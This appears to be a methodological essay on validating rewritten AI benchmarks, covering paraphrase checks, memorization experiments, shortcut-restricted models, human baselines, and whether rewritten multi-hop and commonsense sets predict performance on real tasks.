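Opoku and Banahene looked for unclear rewrites by checking whether several models failed on the same questions. If a paraphrase has lost a necessary detail, more than one model should answer it incorrectly. For each question, they counted the models that answered the original correctly but both paraphrases incorrectly, and flagged the question if at least two of five models did so. To estimate how many questions would be flagged by chance, they shuffled each model's failures among the questions 20,000 times. They also ran the test in reverse, flagging questions that models answered correctly only when paraphrased, which could happen if a paraphrase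 contained a hint.

| Questions | Pattern | Flagged | Expected by chance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Paraphrases harder | 4 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K | Paraphrases easier | 2 | 3.3 | 0.88 |
| ARC | Paraphrases harder | 3 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| ARC | Paraphrases easier | 0 | 0.3 | 1.00 |

ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers paraphrased the questions but not the options. They read the three flagged items and found that every paraphrase kept the necessary information and the right answer. All three items had a short or uninformative question. One original reads "The suspension system of a truck includes the", and a paraphrase of it ends in "is the", which is ungrammatical because all the options are plural.

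The score here depended on how probable each option was as a continuation of the question, not on the model choosing a letter, so a small change in a short question could change which option was selected. The test had therefore found fragile items, including one with a grammatical defect, but no wrong answers.

Shared failures are most useful for deciding which items to read. Shuffling treats a model as equally likely to fail on any question, but questions near the limit of several models' ability will produce shared failures even without a defect. The test can also miss a defect that affects only one of the two paraphrases. Opoku and Banahene read only the items they considered most suspect, and they finished reading after seeing the results.

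Even a faithful paraphrase can change a score. To measure this effect, researchers wrote 60 new math problems and 40 new science questions, which no model could have seen in training, and paraphrased them by the same rules. In the main run, models scored between 3.3 points lower and 8.8 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals. When the researchers had models write the letter of their answer instead, SmolLM2-1.7B went from scoring 8.8 points higher on the science paraphrases than on the originals to scoring 8.8 points lower.

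These differences are imprecise because they come from so few questions. Opoku and Banahene recommend a control set at least as large as the set being tested. For rewrites that alter evidence, edit-only versions can serve as controls.

### Models that can only use the shortcut

The checks so far can rule out other causes of a lower score, but they don't show that the rewrite blocks the shortcut. To show that, a builder needs a model known to depend on the shortcut.

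Trivedi and colleagues tested their single-paragraph version of XLNet, and its answer F1 fell from 67.4 on HotpotQA to 44.1 on the transformed version. A fall like this would be expected if the transform blocks some disconnected reasoning, but stricter labels would also lower the score. It is more useful to compare this model's fall with that of a model that can read all the paragraphs together, which should lose less if the transform works. Trivedi and colleagues report that full XLNet fell by about 18 points, but they measured this in exact match, so it can't be compared with the 23-point fall in F1.

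MuSiQue's filter gives a clearer result because it widened the gap between the two kinds of model from 1.4 to 10.3 F1. The restricted model should also be retrained on the rewritten data, since Min and colleagues' single-hop model regained most of its lost performance that way.

A benchmark builder can check whether a rewrite counters memorization by deliberately training models on some of the original questions. Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on the exact wording of 100 of their 200 GSM8K problems. Relative to the problems left out of training, accuracy on the trained wording rose by 25 points, averaged over four training runs per model. Accuracy on unseen paraphrases of the trained problems rose by 19 points, so about three quarters of the gain remained after paraphrasing (95% interval, 50% to 113%).

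On ARC, paraphrasing the question while keeping the options the same removed none of the benefit of memorization in the one model tested. Rewriting the options as well still left a benefit of about 20 points. The models were small and their training was deliberately concentrated, so the figures may differ for ordinary training. But they are good evidence that a paraphrased benchmark can remain easy for a model that has memorized the original.

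A planted shortcut's failure on a rewrite is informative only if the shortcut worked on the original questions. In the first ARC attempt, the training text ended with the letter of the answer, but the scoring used the text of the options. Accuracy on the leaked questions fell by 18 points. The researchers had decided in advance to count the experiment only if training produced a clear gain, so they discarded the result.

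### Human scores on rewritten questions

Measuring human accuracy can reveal wrong labels and unclear text that the other checks missed. After AFLite filtered SNLI, human accuracy fell by about 10 points and RoBERTa's by 30, so perhaps a third of the model's drop came from items that people also find hard or disagree about.

For the transformed HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues calculated the drop in human performance from the audit of distractors rather than measuring it directly. A direct test would give people single contexts in random order and ask for both a label and an answer. Models shouldn't be given two versions of the same question together, and each person should get only one version because they might remember the first.

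The sample also has to be large enough. If people score around 85% and each version has 200 questions, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about seven points either way. A sample of that size can distinguish a human loss of 5 points from a model's loss of 18, but not from a loss of 10.

### An order for the checks

A builder should look for wrong labels first because they distort every later measurement. Human testing comes last because it is expensive and would be wasted on items that still need repair. The builder should decide what would count as failure before running any models.

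| Step | What to do | Result that counts against the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | Compare a random sample of each kind of edit with the originals, and search the remaining text for replacement evidence | The upper end of the error interval could explain most of the drop |
| 2. Answer key | Give strong models only the necessary evidence and the intermediate answers | Several models give the same "wrong" answer, and a reader finds it defensible |
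| 3. Scoring | Apply the new scoring rule to copies of the original that differ only in their distractors | The score falls nearly as far as on the rewrite |
| 4. Length | Add equally long neutral text to the originals, and count the answers that reach the token limit | The added text causes a similar drop, or the limit cuts off more answers to the rewrite |
| 5. Wording | Test edit-only versions, and read the items that several models fail only after the rewrite | The edit-only score falls nearly as far, or the failures trace back to unclear text |
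| 6. Shortcut | Retrain a model that can only use the shortcut, and compare it with one that can use all the evidence | The restricted model keeps most of its score, or loses no more than the other |
| 7. People | Give the original and rewritten questions to different readers | People lose nearly as many points as the models |

A builder can often fix a failure in steps 1 to 5 by correcting labels, changing the scoring or editing the text, and should then rerun all the checks. A failure in step 6 means the rewrite hasn't removed the shortcut, however low the scores are.

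## Whether rewritten scores predict the intended skill

A rewritten benchmark can pass every check on its labels, scoring and shortcuts and still poorly predict how models will do on other tasks. Even if the checks show that a model needs both the Cold War passage and the India passage to answer a question, a model that is good at such questions may still be bad at tracing a payment through a company's accounts, which is closer to what people want to know about. To find out whether the skill carries over, researchers have to compare scores on the rewritten set with scores on other tasks.

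### Convergent, discriminant and incremental evidence

Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same skill. If the rebuilt MuSiQue questions measure multi-hop reasoning, the models that do best on them should also do best on multi-hop questions that other people wrote from different material, such as hospital records. Agreement with CRiT-QA would be weaker evidence, because both sets started from MuSiQue and use invented facts. A shared topic doesn't guarantee agreement. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that questions relevant to the same use sometimes ranked models quite differently, and occasionally in reverse.

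Scores provide discriminant evidence when they agree less with tests of other skills than with tests of the intended skill. To check this for a multi-hop benchmark, a benchmark builder could write single-hop questions with the same invented names, passage lengths and answer format. If models ranked identically on both sets, the multi-hop set might only be measuring how well models find a sentence in a long text.

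Incremental evidence is an improvement in prediction over what researchers already know about the models. Suppose they want to predict how well models answer questions that require reading several scientific papers. They could first predict this from each model's size and its score on a general exam, then add the rewritten score:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(\text{size, exam, rewritten score}) - R^2(\text{size, exam})$$

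Here $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. To justify the rewrite, the builder should also include the original score in both terms, so that the difference measures what the new version adds to the old one.

Discriminant evidence is hard to get for language models, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at many. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other. They also predicted individual answers, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1, separate scores improved the predictions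 by 0.016 on average for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. By this test, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't mark separate skills. The method can detect separate skills where they exist, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested refusing harmful requests and the other tested not refusing harmless ones.

How benchmarks are scored also affects whether their rankings agree. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two multi-hop sets could therefore agree because both require short exact answers. A sufficiency transform could disagree with its original because it adds a labeling task, regardless of whether it removes shortcuts.

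### A test of revised commonsense benchmarks

The most direct study of whether revised benchmarks predict better than the originals is by Gevers and Daelemans. They tested 23 open models from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Pythia, OPT, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) on four commonsense benchmarks and a revised version of each, two filtered and two paraphrased.

The researchers chose eight tasks as criteria, all of which require a reader to infer something unstated. Three concern people's emotions, sarcasm and mistaken beliefs, three concern what speakers imply, presuppose or indirectly request, and two concern the timing and physical plausibility of events. The researchers also ran three control benchmarks, one on grammar, one on mathematics and logic, and one on graduate-level science, to help separate common sense from general ability.

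They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The revisions mostly kept the order of the originals. The exception was WinoWhat, the paraphrase of WinoGrande. Averaged over the eight tasks, the revised versions predicted accuracy no better than the originals:

| Original | Mean correlation with the tasks | Revision | Mean correlation with the tasks |
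|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | WinoWhat (paraphrased) | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | GoldenSwag (filtered) | 0.335 |
| Social IQA | 0.279 | Filtered Social IQA | 0.282 |
| Physical IQA | 0.379 | Physical IQA-RUP (paraphrased) | 0.373 |

For most pairs and tasks, the interval around the difference in correlation between the original and rewritten versions included zero. The clearest difference favored an original, WinoGrande, whose correlation with False Beliefs was 0.883, compared with 0.351 for its rewrite, WinoWhat. False Beliefs tests whether a model can follow what a mistaken character believes.

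Neither version was very useful for choosing a model. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on a task by 5.7 to 6.3 places on average, compared with about 7.7 for two random orderings of 23 models. Typically, only about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task.

Gevers and Daelemans then tested whether commonsense scores help predict task scores beyond model size, family and control scores. After they adjusted for these factors, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. They also predicted each family's scores using data from the other five. For False Beliefs, the best prediction using commonsense scores had an $R^2$ of 0.483, compared with −0.283 for size and controls alone. For TRIP, a task about sequences of physical events, commonsense scores raised $R^2$ from 0.040 to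 0.451. Gains on the other tasks were smaller, depended on the metric, or didn't appear. Using both versions of the benchmarks rarely gave better predictions than using the more predictive version alone.

Overall, a benchmark correlated less with tasks from its own domain, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other domains, so its label did not indicate which tasks it would predict.

### How far the result carries

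The finding is strong evidence against assuming that a cleaner dataset predicts better, but much weaker evidence that cleaning never helps, partly because the study could easily have missed a modest improvement. The emotion task has 31 items, so a model that gets half right has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. This noise lowers every correlation. If half of the variation between models on a task were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57. The noise affects originals and revisions alike, so it wouldn't favor the originals, but it makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

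The 23 models have 1 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2022 to 2024. Nine are Pythia and OPT models without instruction tuning, so some of the correlations may reflect the gap between old and new models. The strongest current models might also rank differently on the revised questions.

All the scores come from comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed answer options. Gevers and Daelemans chose this method because it is deterministic and works the same way on every task. But it doesn't let a model reason before answering, even though people now have models do this on difficult questions.

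The large difference for WinoGrande also has several possible explanations. It is the clearest of 32 comparisons between an original and its revision, so chance may have exaggerated it. Perhaps paraphrasing removed something useful that WinoGrande measured. Or scores on WinoGrande and False Beliefs may depend on the same general ability or the same surface patterns. In that case the weaker correlation would not count against the revision, because a criterion helps to judge a rewrite only if it is free of the shortcut that the rewrite removes. MMLU-Redux, one of the controls, also predicted False Beliefs, although the part used covers algebra, logic and college mathematics.

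The main limitation of the comparison is that none of the sets is multi-hop. Filtering and paraphrasing mostly preserve what each remaining question requires. REALHOP changes which facts a model must use to answer, so it is more likely to change what the score measures. The commonsense results are a reason to test whether it does.

### Rankings and absolute levels

A rewrite can be useful even if it leaves the ranking of models unchanged. Suppose three models score 85, 80 and 75 on a benchmark and 45, 40 and 35 after a rewrite. The rank correlation is 1, so someone who only wants the best of the three could use either version. But a law firm deciding whether the top model can answer questions about contracts without supervision would badly overestimate it by relying on the 85, if much of that score came from shortcuts. Rank correlations don't measure the drop in scores, so the study of commonsense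 benchmarks doesn't address this problem.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, discuss a well-known image-recognition project that collected new images by the same procedure as the ImageNet benchmark. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. Other image sets gave a similar result. They conclude that ImageNet gives stronger support to claims about how models rank at classifying images than to claims about how often a model will be right.

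The same caution applies to the lower score after a rewrite. The builder partly determines that score, for instance by choosing how many competing paths to add, so it doesn't measure how often models would connect facts correctly in ordinary documents. A rewrite can show that a score was inflated without showing what it should have been. Only a comparison with real tasks can connect a score to a success rate in use.

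Some rewrites change the ranking of models. Tao and colleagues gave 16 models the original LongBench v2 questions and their own long-document questions, which spread the models' scores much more widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first place to twelfth, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from eighth to fourth. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.58, and only about 0.25 when both use the multiple-choice format.

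Much of this change could come from noise in the original ranking. With 216 questions, each original score has a margin of error of about six points, and most of the models are within six points of one another. Tao and colleagues point out that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.6 outrank their predecessors only on the new questions. This is weak evidence in favor of the new ranking, because a newer model isn't necessarily better at multi-hop reasoning. Determining which ranking is more accurate would require an independent measure of multi-hop reasoning.

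### What benchmark builders usually report

Few builders collect this sort of evidence. In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recorded how each paper supported its claims:

| What the paper included | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with benchmarks of similar skills | 35.2% |
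| A human baseline | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The reviewers used a loose standard for the second figure, counting papers that only suggested that their design captured users' needs better. Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

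Benchmark builders are most likely to explain what they mean to measure and least likely to test whether differences in scores could be due to chance. Omitting that test is a particular problem for a rewrite because its claim depends on a difference between two versions. In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from existing ones, and could have inherited any unexamined flaws.

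### A validity argument for a rewritten multi-hop set

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a procedure from educational testing that would help here. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from the scores, list the conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

A reader might conclude that models with higher scores on a rewritten multi-hop set are better at connecting facts across documents and will do better on research tasks that require this skill. The table lists the seven premises behind this conclusion, with the rebuilt MuSiQue questions as a test case.

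| Premise | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the rebuilt MuSiQue questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The answer key is right | Independent review of original and rewritten items | Reviewers accepted 98 of 100 rewritten items |
| 2. Differences between models aren't due to chance | Repeated runs, and error margins for the scores | Error margins for the rise in BNR, but mostly single runs |
| 3. A correct answer requires every fact | Deletion tests with controls, and a retrained model that can only use the shortcut | BNR of 94.4% across three models, but no retrained model |
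| 4. A wrong answer means a failure to connect facts | Scores on each step alone, controls for length and wording, and human scores | About two thirds of wrong answers match a competing path, but no human scores |
| 5. The questions represent the skill | A definition of the skill, and a comparison with questions people really ask | Only planned chains with invented names |
| 6. Scores agree more with other multi-hop tests than with single-hop ones | Rankings of the same models on several sets in different formats | None |
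| 7. Scores predict research tasks better than the original scores do | A criterion task, with controls for size and general ability | None |

Premises 1 to 4 draw on the checks for labels, scoring and shortcuts. Premise 4 needs more care than it usually gets, because a high BNR concerns only correct answers. A model could fail a rebuilt question because a pronoun is unclear or because it missed a sentence in a long passage. Asking about each step separately would help distinguish these failures from a failure to connect the steps. If a model finds the son's manuscript and the museum that displays it but still names the wrong museum, it probably failed to connect the steps.

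Premise 5 is partly a matter of judgment. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their invented entities and planned chains don't cover the full range of natural information needs. Every rebuilt question gives the model a complete chain to follow, whereas a person researching a topic often has to work out which facts are relevant, notice that one is missing, or decide between sources that disagree. If the builder defines the skill as following a stated chain, these gaps don't matter, but the conclusion about research tasks then depends much more on premise 7.

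Reading the score as a success rate, such as "this model connects facts correctly 80% of the time", also requires assuming that the model succeeds as often in use as it does on the benchmark.

Strong evidence for one premise of an argument can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) takes this principle from the educational theorist Michael Kane and adds that, in AI, different teams commonly produce the evidence for separate steps of an argument. That evidence may not combine to support the conclusion, because it concerns different models, versions or conditions.

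Tao and colleagues ranked 16 models on their long-document questions but measured BNR on those questions for only three, which placed seventh, eleventh and fifteenth. There is therefore no direct evidence that the top six models' correct answers depended on every fact. Their scores could be higher partly because they are better at guessing from an incomplete chain of facts. Running the deletion test on all 16 models would check for this.

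The evidence so far suggests that three tested models usually can't answer the rebuilt MuSiQue questions when any supporting passage is missing, and that the most plausible way they succeed is by connecting the facts. An ordinary HotpotQA score supports a much weaker conclusion. The MuSiQue results don't yet show how well the models would do at research.

### Evidence from research and retrieval tasks

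No published study appears to have compared scores on a rewritten multi-hop set with performance on real research or retrieval tasks. The nearest evidence concerns the original HotpotQA. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for models that read long texts, added many retrieved passages to HotpotQA questions and tested 35 models on inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Models' scores on these questions correlated almost linearly with their scores on questions about whole novels. Artificial tasks, such as finding one planted sentence in unrelated essays, predicted performance on realistic tasks less well.

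HotpotQA can therefore predict a useful ability even though models seldom need all its supporting facts. The most likely reason is that HotpotQA and the questions about novels both require finding the right passage among many similar ones. *HELMET* attributes the result to distracting passages, which spread out the models' scores. A rewrite that made HotpotQA a purer test of connecting facts might predict performance on the novels less well. That wouldn't count against the rewrite if questions about novels rarely require connecting facts, so the choice of criterion matters as much as the size of the correlation.

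Web research benchmarks can be poor criteria for judging a rewrite, because many let models answer from memory, which is the shortcut the rewrite is meant to remove. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents (models that browse the web) on an existing benchmark, BrowseComp. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of questions without searching and another 28.5% with search, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without searching and another 49.4% with it. Their totals are close, at 73.0% and 69.8%, but MiniMax relied on memory far more. If researchers used BrowseComp as the criterion, an original dataset that rewards memory could predict its scores better than a rewrite that doesn't.

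The same study introduced 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and BrowseComp rankings didn't reliably predict rankings on the new questions. People needed about as much effort on both sets, so the new questions probably weren't much harder in themselves. Preventing agents from answering from memory changed both scores and rankings here, but because the questions were new, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the shortcut as a paired rewrite would.

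A study of rewritten multi-hop questions should be affordable. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts 14 models' scores on four demanding benchmarks from selected questions in 19 inexpensive ones. Three of the four involve programming. The fourth, GAIA, has 165 questions that require searching and using tools, and Song and colleagues estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on it costs about $0.38 per question, or $63 in total. With 100 selected questions, their predictions for models left out of the fitting were off by less than 4 points on average. None of the 19 benchmarks is a multi-hop reading set. Song and colleagues also selected questions partly because they correlated with the target, so a good prediction doesn't show that the questions measure the same skill.

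Researchers could test the same models on the original MuSiQue questions, the rewritten ones, single-hop questions in the same format, and two research tasks built from recent documents. The first task would require connecting documents, and the second would require finding a single one. If the rewritten questions measure the intended skill better, adding their scores to the original scores, single-hop scores and model size should improve predictions of performance on the first task, but only slightly on the second.

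The study would need more models than most such studies use. With 23 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.8. That range is too wide to distinguish a good predictor from a slightly better one. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, so adding families would help more than adding sizes of the same model.
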